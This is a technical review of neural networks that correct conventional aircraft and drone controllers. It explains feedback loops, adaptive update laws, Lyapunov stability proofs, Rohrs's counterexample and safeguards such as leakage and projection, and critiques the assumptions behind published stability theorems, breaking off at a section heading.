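# Neural networks that correct a conventional controller: how they work, how they fail and how far they can be assured

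## How a neural network is added to a conventional controller

Automatic controllers keep aircraft level, hold drones on course and guide robot arms along their paths. Most use a fixed formula that engineers derived from a mathematical model of the machine, and the formula works as long as the machine behaves roughly like the model. Damage to a wing, a strong wind or the cushion of air under a landing drone can make the machine behave differently. One remedy is to keep the formula (the baseline controller) and add a neural network (the corrective network), which is a function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights. The corrective network reads the same sensors as the baseline controller and changes the baseline controller's commands. Flight-control engineers took up neural networks in the 1990s to cope with unexpected faults and unusual flying conditions (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues,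 2026, *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*).

### The feedback loop

Engineers call the machine under control the plant. In the terms used by a University of Illinois course, sensors measure the quantity of interest, actuators (such as a motor or the hydraulic jack behind a rudder) act on the plant, and the controller uses a rule, the control law, to turn sensor signals into actuator commands. The controller moves the plant, and the plant's motion changes the controller's next command. Teaching material from Caltech defines feedback as this mutual influence. Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, credits feedback with suppressing disturbances, following commands and making good systems from bad components. He lists two drawbacks of feedback: it carries measurement noise into the system, and it may cause instability.

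As an example of a plant with a single state, let x be a vehicle's tilt away from level, and let it obey dx/dt = x + u, where u is the actuator command. With u = 0, a tilt of 1 grows to 2.7 in one second and to 7.4 in two. The baseline controller opposes the measured tilt with the command u = -3x, where the factor 3 is the controller's gain. Substituting this command gives dx/dt = x - 3x = -2x, so a tilt of 1 now shrinks to 0.14 in one second.

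A pilot usually wants a tilt r other than level, so the baseline becomes u = -3x + 2r. The loop then obeys dx/dt = -2x + 2r, and the tilt settles at r. Designers often express this desired response as a separate reference model, here dxm/dt = -2xm + 2r, and run it in the flight computer alongside the real plant. The difference xm - x is the tracking error. If the plant matches its design model and x and xm start equal, the tracking error stays at zero, so a persistent error is evidence that the plant differs from its design model. Most corrective networks that change in flight use the tracking error to do so.

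A digital controller goes round the loop many times a second. Suppose the pilot has asked for r = 1, the tilt has reached 0.8, and a steady wind, absent from the model, subtracts 0.1 from dx/dt. The sensor reports 0.8. The baseline controller computes -3(0.8) + 2(1) = -0.4. The network takes the same 0.8, perhaps with airspeed and other measurements, and outputs +0.1. The computer adds the two,

u = u_baseline + u_network = -0.4 + 0.1 = -0.3,

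and sends the sum to the actuator. The tilt then changes at 0.8 - 0.3 - 0.1 = 0.4 per second, which is the reference model's rate at that tilt; without the network it would have been 0.3. A hundredth of a second later the tilt is 0.804, the sensor reports that, and the cycle repeats with a measurement that the network's own output helped to produce.

Real vehicles run several such loops, one inside another. *Neural Lander* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2018) describes a drone whose position controller updates about 10 times a second, its attitude controller more than 100 times and its motor-speed control more than 5,000 times. The neural network corrects the position controller, which is the slow outer loop.

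### Where the correction enters

Adding the network's output to the actuator command is the oldest arrangement. *Stabilized Adaptive Neural Network Based Control System* (Huang, Eilbert and Engel, 1996), a patent that Northrop Grumman filed in November 1993, first reviews the drawbacks of three alternatives. A network that replaces the controller altogether needs a great deal of training and offers no guarantee of stability. A network that only retunes the baseline's gains is limited by the baseline's structure. A network that gradually takes over from the feedback controller may never finish doing so if disturbances are frequent. The patented design keeps a fixed controller for basic stability, adds a network that compares the measured response with a model, and passes the network's output through a limiter. The limiter tightens when the network's inputs fall outside its training patterns.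 The patent's simulation provides evidence of better tracking, but it doesn't test the limiter, which was left out because the network's signals stayed small.

A different arrangement leaves the baseline loop alone and changes the reference that the loop follows. If a drone always cuts its corners, the network can set a reference with a wider corner than the one desired. *Design of Deep Neural Networks as Add-on Blocks* (Zhou, Helwa and Schoellig, 2017) shows that such a network has to compute the inverse of the whole baseline loop, which means finding the reference that will produce the desired output a given number of time steps later. In earlier quadrotor flights, the method cut the average tracking error by 43 per cent on 30 trajectories that were not in the training data.

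Zhou and colleagues argue that this placement is less prone to instability because the baseline provides stability, while the network only improves tracking and can run at a lower rate. Their argument requires the baseline loop to be stable already and its inverse to be stable too. A vehicle that first moves the wrong way when it receives a command has an unstable inverse, and computing that inverse accurately would require ever larger references. In the version they recommend for nonlinear plants, the network reads the current state as well as the desired path, which lets it compensate for some disturbances but also puts it inside a feedback loop. In the running example, a network that shifts the reference by qx gives dx/dt = -2x + 2qx, so the tilt grows if q is above 1. For linear plants, they offer a variant that reads only desired outputs and its own past references. This variant adds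 no path from the sensors, but it can't help compensate for disturbances.

The remaining place for the correction is the model of the plant inside the controller. Most neural flight control has used it.

### Dynamic inversion and its errors

Many modern flight controllers compute their command by solving a model of the aircraft backwards, a method called dynamic inversion. The designer chooses how fast the state should change, sets that equal to the rate the model predicts for a given command, and solves for the command. In the running example, the desired rate is -2x and the model is dx/dt = x + u. Setting x + u = -2x gives u = -3x, so the baseline controller is already a dynamic inversion. The method is attractive for aircraft because one formula can replace many linear controllers that each have to be tuned for a particular speed and altitude. Miller's *Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Baseline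 Control Law* describes a controller of this kind that NASA flew on an F/A-18 as the baseline for research into simple adaptive elements.

Inversion leaves an error when the model of the plant is wrong. Suppose the designer chooses the command u = -3x to produce dx/dt = -2x, but the real plant is dx/dt = 1.8x + u. The command then produces dx/dt = -1.2x, and the difference of 0.8x is the inversion error. If the true coefficient were 3.5, the same command would produce dx/dt = +0.5x, and x would grow instead of decaying. In *Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control using Neural Networks*, Calise and Rysdyk add a network that estimates the inversion error and subtract that estimate from the desired rate before inverting. If the estimate is exact, the error disappears and the plant follows its reference model.

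Calise and Rysdyk tested their design in simulation on the XV-15 tiltrotor, which takes off as a helicopter and tilts its rotors forward to cruise as an aeroplane. This is a demanding test because the controls exchange functions during the transition, with the stick governing speed in one configuration and climb in the other. They inverted a single linear model, valid at only one operating point, and intentionally left a large inversion error for the network to correct.

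The inversion error depends on the command, the command contains the network's output, and the network is supposed to output the inversion error. Calise and Rysdyk call this a fixed-point problem. Suppose the actuator is b times as effective as the model assumes, so that the plant is dx/dt = x + bu while the controller still inverts x + u. The inversion error is then (b - 1)u. Raising the network's output by one unit lowers u by one unit and changes the error by 1 - b. Repeated correction converges if 1 - b lies between -1 and 1, which means b must be between 0 and 2. Johnson and Kannan, in *Adaptive Flight Control for an Autonomous Unmanned Helicopter*, give the general form of this sufficient condition for a single control, which is that the model must have the correct sign for the control's effect and assume more than half its true strength. The condition is therefore not met if damage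 reverses the control's effect and the model keeps the old sign.

### Frozen weights, adapting weights and depth

Designs differ in which weights may change while the vehicle is moving. Shi and colleagues trained the *Neural Lander* network on recorded flights, then froze its weights before installing it. A frozen network always computes the same correction for the same inputs, so an analyst can examine it before flight. Its limitation is the training data. Patil, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-Based Deep Residual Neural Network (ResNet) Adaptive Control*, question how well such data match the uncertainties the vehicle will meet, and note that suitable data can be expensive or impossible to obtain. Patil, Griffis and colleagues (2023), in *Simultaneous Online System Identification and Control*, add that a small training error does not prove that the network has captured the plant's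 behaviour. If the recorded motions were too uniform, many different networks fit them equally well but give different outputs elsewhere.

The alternative is online adaptation, in which a weight-update law changes the weights during operation, usually in the direction that reduces the tracking error. How much of the network it may change depends on the network's structure. The simplest kind computes

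N(x) = w1 f1(x) + w2 f2(x) + ...

where the designer picks the functions f1, f2 and so on in advance and only the weights w change. Such a network is linear in its weights, however curved the functions are. A shallow network with one hidden layer also adjusts the functions, as in N(x) = w tanh(vx), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve and v is an inner weight. A deep network stacks several such layers, as in w tanh(v2 tanh(v1 x)).

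The networks of the first decade were mostly shallow. The 1993 patent filing used a single hidden layer of two units, and Johnson and Kannan also used one hidden layer in 2002. In 2022, O'Connell, Shi and colleagues still described neural adaptive control as mostly limited to shallow or single-layer networks without prior training, in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*. Some of the early work was done in flight programmes. Johnson and Kannan pointed to an earlier US Air Force programme that had ended with a flight of a neural adaptive controller on the X-36, an experimental tailless fighter, and NASA and Boeing's F-15 programme ran from 1999 to 2009.

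A network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded region if it has enough units. Designers add more layers because, in practice, deeper networks represent complicated functions better and carry over better to new inputs. *Deep Model Reference Adaptive Control* (Joshi and Chowdhary, 2019) states this as an assumption, since the theoretical reasons were still under investigation. *Neural-Fly* gives a more specific reason. Its inner layers, trained on 12 minutes of flight in six wind conditions, supply a small set of functions that suit that drone's aerodynamics in any wind. A small set of well-chosen functions adapts faster than a large set of generic ones.

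Both of these designs adapt only the last layer in real time. That layer is linear in its weights, so the older theory still applies to it. In *Neural-Fly* the inner layers stay frozen in flight. O'Connell and colleagues say they froze them because a drone's computer could not retrain a whole network at the control loop's 100 or so cycles a second, and because adapting the whole network could produce unpredictable outputs that destabilise the loop. Joshi and Chowdhary occasionally retrain their inner layers in batches, on data from the current run, and hold them fixed in between.

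A group around Warren Dixon at the University of Florida instead derived update laws for every layer. The difficulty was in proving stability, which for adaptive controllers is done with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity whose steady fall proves that a system settles. When the network is linear in its weights, the error in its output is proportional to the error in its weights, and the update law can cancel the term that this error adds to the Lyapunov function's rate of change. For an inner weight, the proportionality is only approximate. For example, if the output is tanh(vx) with x = 1 and the correct value of v is 1, a straight-line extrapolation from v = 0.8 to the correct weight misses the true output by 0.014. From v = 3, it misses by 0.21, and the curve there is so flat that the tracking error barely changes the weight. Patil (2026), in *Adaptive Control as an Information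 Gradient Flow*, explains that the every-layer analysis makes this straight-line approximation for all the weights at once and treats the remainder as a bounded disturbance.

A theorem about one kind of network therefore has to be proved again for the next. Joshi and Chowdhary point out that the analysis for networks linear in their weights does not directly apply even to a network with a single hidden layer. The Florida group's first result covering every layer was for ordinary deep networks. Residual networks have shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, and these blocked the earlier layer-by-layer expansion, so Patil and colleagues needed a new derivation in 2024. Their simulations also show how much the results depend on the starting weights. They ran 10,000 random starts and found a 64 per cent improvement for the residual network, but this compares the best run of each architecture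 and does not describe a typical start.

Three papers from 2025 describe further variants. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* selects a single layer to adapt after a fault. *LyLA-Therm* adds randomness to the weight updates so that the network explores. *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* uses a transformer, the architecture behind large language models.

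### The network as a second feedback path

In all these designs, apart from the variant of the reference-shifting network that reads no measurements, the network's output moves the plant and the plant's motion changes the network's input. The vehicle then has two feedback paths where it had one. Near level flight the output of a smooth network is roughly a constant plus kx, where k is its slope. Leave out the constant, which only shifts the resting point, and the running example becomes

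dx/dt = x - 3x + kx = (k - 2)x.

A network with slope k changes the baseline's gain of 3 to an effective gain of 3 - k, and this plant is stable only if the effective gain is above 1. With a slope of +2.5, the effective gain is 0.5, so the loop obeys dx/dt = +0.5x and any small tilt doubles every 1.4 seconds.

Testing the parts separately would not reveal the instability. The baseline controller and the plant settle quickly together, and the network alone only maps an input to an output, so it cannot oscillate or run away. Its output can also look harmless. The function 0.5 tanh(5x) has slope 2.5 at zero, but its output never exceeds 0.5, a sixth of the baseline's command at x = 1. In the loop, it drives the tilt away from level until the tilt settles at about 0.18 on one side or the other. A cap on the size of the correction, like the limiter in the Northrop Grumman patent, limits how far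 the tilt moves in this case, but it does not change the slope at zero or restore stability there.

Even a network that fits its training data perfectly can make the system unstable. For example, the vehicle may have had extra aerodynamic damping during training, so that the plant was dx/dt = x - 2.5x + u. A network with output +2.5x cancels the damping exactly and gives the desired dx/dt = -2x. If the damping later fades, say in thinner air, the same weights give dx/dt = +0.5x, so x grows.

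A slope of the opposite sign, k = -5, raises the effective gain to 8. The tilt then dies away faster, but the loop has a smaller stability margin, which is the amount of extra gain or delay it can take before it becomes unstable. The example tolerates a delay of 0.44 seconds between sensor and actuator with the baseline alone, but only 0.18 seconds with an effective gain of 8. A slow sensor filter that did no harm before the network was installed could now cause an oscillation.

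Shi and colleagues treat this as one of the main obstacles to using deep networks in flight, because such networks can produce unpredictable outputs inside the loop. They cap the network's slope by rescaling each layer's weights during training, which keeps the product of the layers' largest stretching factors below a chosen number. The network's slope can never exceed that product. In the running example, a cap just under 2 would exclude the unstable case, but it would also prevent the network from cancelling a real damping term of -2.5x. Their stability theorem requires the baseline's feedback gain to exceed the slope cap multiplied by a factor for how fast the command changes from step to step. A companion condition compares the cap with the effectiveness of the rotors, so no single slope is given as safe for all vehicles.

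Online adaptation changes k during operation, and other parts of the vehicle can cause it to change in the wrong direction. When an actuator reaches its limit, the plant moves less than the controller asked, the tracking error grows, and the update law responds as though the model were wrong. Johnson and Kannan counter this by shifting the reference model back by an estimate of the motion the plant failed to make, which removes the limit's effect from the tracking error. Emami and colleagues warn that, after severe structural damage or actuator faults, a baseline controller built on the undamaged model, with a network working alongside it, can produce amplified commands. A faulty sensor that feeds both the baseline controller and the network can cause errors in both.

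Assurance therefore has to cover the plant, the baseline controller and the network running together. The example is stable only if k is below 2, a limit set by the plant and the baseline controller. A network with slope 1.5 is safe when the baseline gain is 3. If the gain is 2, the same network makes the tilt grow, even though the baseline controller still stabilises the plant by itself.

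## Stability proofs and the counterexamples to them

In the running example, a frozen network is safe if its slope k stays below 2. Online adaptation changes k during the flight, so a stability proof has to account for the weights as well as the tilt. Lyapunov's method combines the tracking error and the error in the weights into a single number, and the designer chooses an update law that stops this number from rising.

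### Deriving an update law

Suppose the real plant is dx/dt = 1.8x + u, while the baseline controller assumes x + u. Let the network have one weight w and output wx, so that the command is u = -3x + 2r + wx. The tilt then obeys

dx/dt = -2x + 2r + (0.8 + w)x.

The ideal weight is w* = -0.8, which cancels the unmodelled 0.8x. Write h = w* - w for the weight error. Subtracting the tilt equation from the reference model, dxm/dt = -2xm + 2r, gives the behaviour of the tracking error e = xm - x:

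de/dt = -2e + hx.

The first term shrinks the error. The second may do anything, because nobody knows h. As a Lyapunov function, take

V = e²/2 + h²/(2γ),

where γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. V is zero only when both errors are zero. The ideal weight is constant, so h changes at the rate -dw/dt, and differentiating V gives

dV/dt = -2e² + h(xe - (dw/dt)/γ).

The designer cannot measure h, but can make the bracket that multiplies it vanish by choosing

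dw/dt = γxe.

This is the update law, with adaptation rate γ. It needs only the measured tilt and the tracking error. If the tilt is positive and larger than the reference model's, e is negative, so the weight falls and the network pushes harder towards level. The derivative reduces to dV/dt = -2e², so V can never rise.

This limits both errors from the start. If e and w are initially zero, the tracking error can never exceed 0.8/√γ, which is about 0.25 for γ = 10. Barbalat's lemma then shows that e tends to zero, but h need not. If the pilot asks for level flight, x and e decay to zero, the update stops, and the weight stays at the value it has reached. A final weight of -0.3 is consistent with the theorem, even though the correct value is -0.8.

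### The remainder that the network cannot represent

Real mismatches are never exactly wx. Let d stand for everything the network cannot represent, including gusts, and suppose it is at most 0.4 in size:

de/dt = -2e + hx + d.

With the same update law, dV/dt = -2e² + ed, which is at most -2|e|(|e| - 0.2). V is therefore sure to fall only while the size of the error exceeds 0.2. At an error of 0.5, V falls by at least 0.3 per second, but at an error of 0.1 it may rise by up to 0.02 per second.

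V can keep rising while |e| is below 0.2. Because e is small there, the rise goes into the weight error, which can later push the tracking error back above 0.2. So 0.2 is not an ultimate bound, meaning a size below which the error eventually stays. If some other mechanism keeps |h| below 2, the ultimate bound is √(0.04 + 4/γ), or 0.66 for γ = 10. If nothing limits h, this argument gives no ultimate bound.

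The weights can drift inside the band. Suppose the design model is correct, so the ideal weight is zero, and the pilot asks for level flight in a steady wind that makes d = 0.4. Then xm = 0, e = -x and dw/dt = -γx², so the weight can only fall. The effective gain is K = 3 - w, and the tilt stays close to -0.4/(K - 1), so (K - 1)³ grows by about 0.48γ every second. With γ = 10, K climbs from 3 to 13 in six minutes. The tracking error meanwhile falls from 0.2 to 0.03, so an engineer who watched only the error would think the controller was improving.

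### Delay and Rohrs's counterexample

The price of the higher gain appears once the loop contains a delay T between sensor and actuator:

dx/dt = x - Kx(t - T).

At the edge of stability the tilt oscillates with constant amplitude at some frequency ω. Substituting such an oscillation gives K cos(ωT) = 1 and K sin(ωT) = ω, and hence

T = arccos(1/K) / √(K² - 1).

The tolerable delay falls from 0.435 seconds at K = 3 to 0.115 seconds at K = 13. A vehicle with a total delay of 0.15 seconds starts well within this limit, but the drifting weight raises K until the delay exceeds the limit after about 2 minutes 20 seconds, near K = 9.9. The resulting oscillation increases x², which drives the weight down faster and raises the gain further.

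Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983) that this weakness was general. They studied adaptive controllers for linear plants that had no neural network but used the same kind of update law. Researchers had proved many of these algorithms stable in the late 1970s, but all the proofs assumed that the designer knows the plant's relative degree, which is roughly the number of stages of lag between a fast command and the response. Actuators, flexible structures and filters add stages that no model includes.

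Rohrs and colleagues start from the structure of the update law, which multiplies the error by a measured signal and integrates the product to get a weight. The controller then multiplies this weight by the same signal. If the error and the signal both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, their product generally has a non-zero average, and its integral grows without limit. If the two sine waves are in phase, with amplitudes a and c, the weight moves by an average of γac/2 per second. A small but persistent error can therefore produce an arbitrarily large gain. In their terms, the adaptation mechanism contains operators of infinite gain.

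A sinusoidal command can trigger the instability if it is at the frequency where the plant, with its neglected lag, responds half a cycle late. So can a disturbance of the measured output at any frequency, including a constant offset. Designers can keep dangerous commands out, but they cannot rule out disturbances such as the 60 Hz hum of mains electricity, an everyday example given by Rohrs and colleagues.

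The standard simulation uses a first-order plant with a pair of well-damped extra lags. A command of 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1t) made the system unstable within 20 seconds, while a slightly larger sine wave at 8 radians per second did not. With a constant command and a small disturbance at 8 radians per second, the output looked settled for minutes while a controller parameter drifted towards instability. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". That conclusion applies to the update laws published at the time, which had no safeguard against drift.

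A high adaptation rate reduces the delay that the loop can tolerate, even without drift. While the running example holds a tilt of 1, the update law integrates the tracking error, so for small deviations the network acts like the integral term of a proportional-integral controller. The table lists the ultimate bound from the delay-free proof (for |h| below 2 and |d| at most 0.4) alongside the delay that the loop tolerates near that tilt when the design model is correct.

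| Adaptation rate γ | Proved bound on the tracking error | Tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.39 s |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.16 s |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.020 s |

Raising γ makes the theorem's guarantee look better but makes the vehicle more fragile. Larger commands can also make it more fragile, because the strength of the integral action is γx², where x is the tilt. A controller with γ = 10 therefore has the same integral action at a tilt of 2 as one with γ = 40 at a tilt of 1. Rohrs and colleagues stress that the stability of an adaptive loop depends on its inputs in this way, whereas the stability of a fixed linear loop does not.

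### Leakage, projection, dead zones and excitation

Leakage adds a term that pulls the weight back towards zero, giving dw/dt = γ(xe - σw). With γ = 10, σ = 0.1, an ideal weight of -0.8 and a remainder of at most 0.4, the derivative satisfies dV/dt ≤ -V + 0.072. The tracking error then ends up below 0.38 and the weight error below 1.2. These ultimate bounds rule out unlimited drift. But the limit on the weight error is larger than the magnitude of the ideal weight, so a network that had learned nothing, with its weight still at zero, would also satisfy it.

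Leakage also pulls weights away from their correct values. With no disturbance and a commanded tilt of 1, the weight settles at -0.68 instead of -0.8, and the tilt stays 6 per cent too high.

The damage is greater when the baseline controller depends on the network. If the plant is dx/dt = 3.5x + u, the baseline alone lets the tilt grow, and the loop is stable only when w is below -0.5. Suppose γ = 1, σ = 0.01, and the aircraft starts almost level with w = 0. The tilt grows to about 0.5 and drives the weight down to about -1, and then the tilt dies away. Leakage then raises the weight above -0.5 in 69 seconds. The tilt grows again from almost zero and reaches a second peak, near 0.3, about 160 seconds after the first.

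Engineers call such short, violent episodes between long quiet periods "bursting". Bursting can also happen without leakage. The weights drift during quiet flight until the loop oscillates, and the oscillation supplies the information that corrects them. A short test flight may fall entirely within a quiet period and so show no bursting.

Projection stops the update at the edge of a permitted set. If the designer keeps w between -1 and 1, K stays between 2 and 4, and a correctly modelled plant always tolerates 0.34 seconds of delay. The designer has to know in advance that the set contains the ideal weight. For the plant with coefficient 3.5, the ideal weight is -2.5, so a network with its weight held at -1 would keep the vehicle stable but could not restore its intended response.

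The most direct answers to Rohrs's counterexample use projection. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a smooth form of it to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics without the earlier restrictions on the starting state. The thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* describes finding practically meaningful stability margins for adaptive systems as a problem open since the early 1980s, and offers a solution. Both results apply only to linear plants whose states can all be measured, so they don't cover the nonlinear plants for which designers want neural networks.

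A dead zone switches the update off while the error is small. In the drift example, freezing the weight whenever |e| is 0.2 or less stops the drift. The designer needs a reliable figure for the largest disturbance to set the threshold, and the update can't reduce errors that are already below it. If the wind disturbance is actually 0.6, the weight drifts until K reaches 4 and then stops.

Persistent excitation removes the cause of drift. A signal is persistently exciting if every time interval of some fixed length contains enough information to determine all the weights. A constant tilt of 1 is enough to determine a single weight. It is not enough for a network w1x + w2x³, where x is the tilt, because the output then depends only on the sum of the weights. Errors of +5 and -5 in the two weights cancel at that tilt but produce an output error of 30 at a tilt of 2. With thousands of weights,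 the vehicle would have to move in a great many ways, which is undesirable in a damaged aircraft.

Concurrent learning reduces the need for persistent excitation by storing informative samples and replaying them in each update. *System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation* (2025) applies it to deep networks, in an update law that also uses leakage and projection. Patil (2026), in *Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning*, points out that the method normally depends on an estimate of the state's rate of change. When velocity measurements were noisy, the versions that used such an estimate became up to eight times less accurate. Stored samples also become outdated if the aircraft is damaged, because they describe it as it was before the damage.

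### L1 adaptive control

None of the adaptation rates in the table gives both tight tracking and tolerance of delay. L1 adaptive control, which Naira Hovakimyan and Chengyu Cao set out in a book subtitled *Guaranteed Robustness with Fast Adaptation*, tries to achieve both by separating the speed of adaptation from the speed of the control action. The controller runs a predictor beside the plant and adapts very quickly so that the predictor matches the measurements. It then passes the resulting correction through a low-pass filter, which lets only slow changes reach the actuator.

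The running example shows what this achieves. Suppose the adaptation is so fast that the estimated mismatch equals the true one at every moment, and the filter passes changes slower than c radians per second. Eliminating the estimate from the equations leaves the correction

u_network = -cx - 2c × (integral of x - r).

The loop tolerates a delay of 0.24 seconds with c = 2 and 0.11 seconds with c = 10. Faster adaptation does not reduce these limits, because they depend only on the filter. The plain update law at γ = 100 tolerated 0.020 seconds.

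The main argument against L1 control also rests on this formula. The formula describes a fixed proportional-integral controller, which an engineer could have written down without adaptation. The derivation does not depend on the form of the mismatch, so a nonlinear mismatch leads to the same fixed controller as long as the estimate is fast and stays within its limits. Critics conclude that the adaptive part adds little and that the filter prevents the controller from cancelling fast disturbances.

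Defenders answer that resemblance to a known linear controller makes the delay margin and the transients predictable. They can also cite flights in which an L1 controller stayed stable on a small unmanned aircraft with Rohrs-style dynamics deliberately added. For assurance, the defenders' argument is stronger, but it supports using the filter and gives no support to a network whose correction reaches the actuators unfiltered.

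### Theorems for deep networks

*Deep Model Reference Adaptive Control* replaces its inner layers at intervals, so its proof has to survive a sudden change in the functions that the last layer combines. The plant in Theorem 1 is dx/dt = Ax + B(u + Δ(x)), where A and B are known and the unknown Δ enters through the same channel as the command. Joshi and Chowdhary assume that for any set of inner-layer functions there are ideal last-layer weights, within a known limit, that reproduce Δ to within ε1 over a known region of states. Replacing the inner layers may change the network's output by at most ε2. The theorem then guarantees that the tracking error and the weight error stay bounded. The Lyapunov function falls whenever the tracking error exceeds

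2 λmax(P)(ε1 + ε2) / λmin(Q),

where P and Q are matrices derived from the reference model, and λmax and λmin are their largest and smallest eigenvalues. In the running example P = 1 and Q = 4, so the threshold is half of ε1 + ε2. A fitting error of 0.1 and a jump of 0.3 when the inner layers change give the familiar 0.2. As with one weight, this is a threshold for V to fall and not yet an ultimate bound.

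The printed derivation contains two mistakes. It defines the error as desired minus actual state but uses the sign for actual minus desired, and an extra factor of one half in V prevents the weight terms from cancelling exactly. Both are easy to fix without changing the form of the theorem, but code that followed the equations as printed would drive the weights towards their limits.

A second theorem gives a number of independent training samples sufficient for a chosen accuracy: (kN ln 2 + ln(2/δ))/ε² for N weights of k bits each, an error of ε and a failure probability of δ. The network that Joshi and Chowdhary simulated has 20,000 weights between its two hidden layers alone. For those weights, at 32 bits each and an error of 0.1, the formula gives about 44 million samples, while the buffer held 250. Fewer samples may well be enough, and the simulated drone did track well, but the theorem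 can't explain that result.

The controller has two later versions. *Stochastic Deep Model Reference Adaptive Control* (Joshi and Chowdhary, 2021) treats the network's weights as random quantities and reports that this randomness supplies excitation. *Asynchronous Deep Model Reference Adaptive Control* (Joshi, Virdi and Chowdhary, 2020) reports flight tests of the design on a quadcopter.

When every layer adapts, the straight-line approximation described earlier leaves its own remainder. In their 2024 theorem for residual networks, Patil and colleagues handle this remainder by adding a switching term to the command. The term has a fixed size σs, and its direction depends only on the sign of the error. The plant is dx/dt = f(x) + u, with f unknown. They assume that residual networks can approximate any continuous function over the region of interest, that the ideal weights lie within a known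 limit, that the initial tracking and weight errors are small enough, and that σs exceeds the fitting error plus the largest remainder. Under these assumptions, the tracking error tends to zero and every signal stays bounded.

This conclusion is stronger than an ultimate bound, but it depends heavily on σs. Patil and colleagues set σs to 2 in their simulations without giving a value for the remainder it has to exceed. Delay also makes a switching command chatter back and forth. For example, an error driven at 2 units per second overshoots by about 0.1 if the sign change takes effect 0.05 seconds late.

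They also simulated the controller without switching, using a form of leakage that weakens as the error shrinks. They raised the ordinary feedback gain from 2 to 20, and the error settled within 0.15 after an initial transient. In the running example, the same decay rate of 20 needs K = 21, and the loop then tolerates a delay of only 0.073 seconds.

The theorems from Dixon's group usually assume that the remainder has a known limit. *Bounds on Deep Neural Network Partial Derivatives with Respect to Parameters* (Patil, Fallin and colleagues, 2025) derives formulas for the constants behind that limit in ordinary fully connected networks. For a network with k hidden layers, the bound on the second derivatives contains the weight limit of each layer raised to the power 2k - 1. If that weight limit is 10, the factor is 10 for one hidden layer and a billion for five. No actuator could supply a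 switching term sized to the resulting limit on the remainder, though the true remainder may be far smaller.

None of this shows that the network learns the plant. Patil and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the earlier results for all layers gave no guarantees about estimating the weights. In Patil's 2026 work on neural differential equations, a network supplies the rate of change, and training compares whole predicted paths with measured ones. This work does bound the weight error, but it assumes that a stabilising baseline keeps the vehicle's state bounded, so it cannot also prove that the control loop is stable.

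The first guarantee's bound on the final weight error is also loose. Patil uses projection to keep the weights within a limit M, apart from a small margin, which already keeps the weight error below about 2M. The formula for the final weight error always gives a value above 2M. Patil acknowledges that, without excitation, no update law can locate the weights more precisely than to within the projection set.

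### Guarantees under random disturbances

Two of the 2025 designs guarantee stability with some probability rather than with certainty. *LyLA-Therm* adds noise to the weight updates and reduces it as tracking improves. In simulations of a five-dimensional system, the tracking error was about 20 per cent lower than with the noise-free update. The stability condition subtracts a term proportional to the number of weights from the feedback gain, so a larger network needs either weaker noise or a higher gain, which reduces tolerance of delay.

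LyAT is a transformer controller for noisy plants. Its theorem assumes that the control effectiveness is known, that the network can represent the unknown terms to within a fixed error, that the initial errors lie in a specified set, and that the gains satisfy an inequality involving the network's curvature. Under these assumptions, after some time the combined tracking and weight error stays below a stated size forever, with probability at least 1 - ϑ, where ϑ is a computed risk.

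The word "forever" makes the claim too strong. If the correction in the running example is perfect and steady random noise gives the tilt a standard deviation of 0.05, the chance that the tilt exceeds 0.2 at any given moment is about 1 in 16,000. Given unlimited time, the tilt is certain to exceed 0.2, or any other level. A sound guarantee would have to refer to a single moment or to a flight of fixed length.

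The published settings allow a second check. *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* reports a drone flight with a feedback gain of 0.8, leakage of 0.000001, an adaptation rate of 0.02 and a weight limit of 10. In the theorem, the smaller of the feedback gain and the leakage sets the speed of convergence, which here is the leakage. With these values, the guaranteed limit on the combined error is 100 or more, even if the network fits perfectly and there is no noise. The drone's actual tracking error peaked at about 1.5 metres. The gain inequality would also require a curvature constant below five billionths. The theorem's remainder bound comes from the formulas of Patil and colleagues, which exclude the standard rectified linear unit because its slope jumps at zero. The LyAT network uses that unit. The flight is evidence that the controller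 worked on that drone, but the theorem does not explain why it worked.

### Conditions the vehicle has to meet

All these control theorems rely on a bound on the fitting error that holds only over a limited region of states. Suppose the figure of 0.4 for d is valid for tilts up to 1. If the ultimate bound on the tracking error is 0.66, the reference model must stay below 0.34. Otherwise the tilt may leave the region, and the proof would no longer apply. Joshi and Chowdhary claim their result for any starting state inside the region, but a state that starts there can later leave. In 2024, Patil and colleagues ensure that the state stays inside by restricting the initial errors, including the weight errors, which nobody can measure before take-off.

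An ultimate bound also doesn't limit the tracking error before the system settles. If damage changes the plant's coefficient from 1 to 3.5 in flight, the weight error jumps to 2.5. Even with no remainder and γ = 10, the Lyapunov function then allows the tracking error to reach 0.79 before it converges to zero. An error that large would satisfy the theorem even if it made the aircraft hit an obstacle.

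The theorems do not account for actuator limits. Suppose the model in the running example is correct, but the actuator can deliver only commands between -1 and 1. At a tilt of 1.1, the strongest opposing command leaves dx/dt = +0.1, so the tilt grows whatever the controller or the network does. Shifting the reference model, as Johnson and Kannan do, keeps the weights from adapting to errors caused by the actuator limit, but it does not extend the actuator's range.

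The proofs also assume that the controller updates continuously, while the LyAT drone received new commands about 20 times a second. A wait of up to 0.05 seconds matters little at K = 3, but with γ = 100, as in the table, 0.05 seconds is more than twice the delay the loop can tolerate.

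## Computing bounds on the combined system's behaviour

The stability proofs hold for any network that meets their assumptions, but they depend on constants that nobody has measured, such as the largest fitting error. For a frozen network, software can instead use the actual weights, along with the baseline formula, a model of the plant and a range of starting states, to compute a region that the state cannot leave during a stated time. A test flight can't establish such a region, because it follows one path from one starting state.

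### Bounding the network's output

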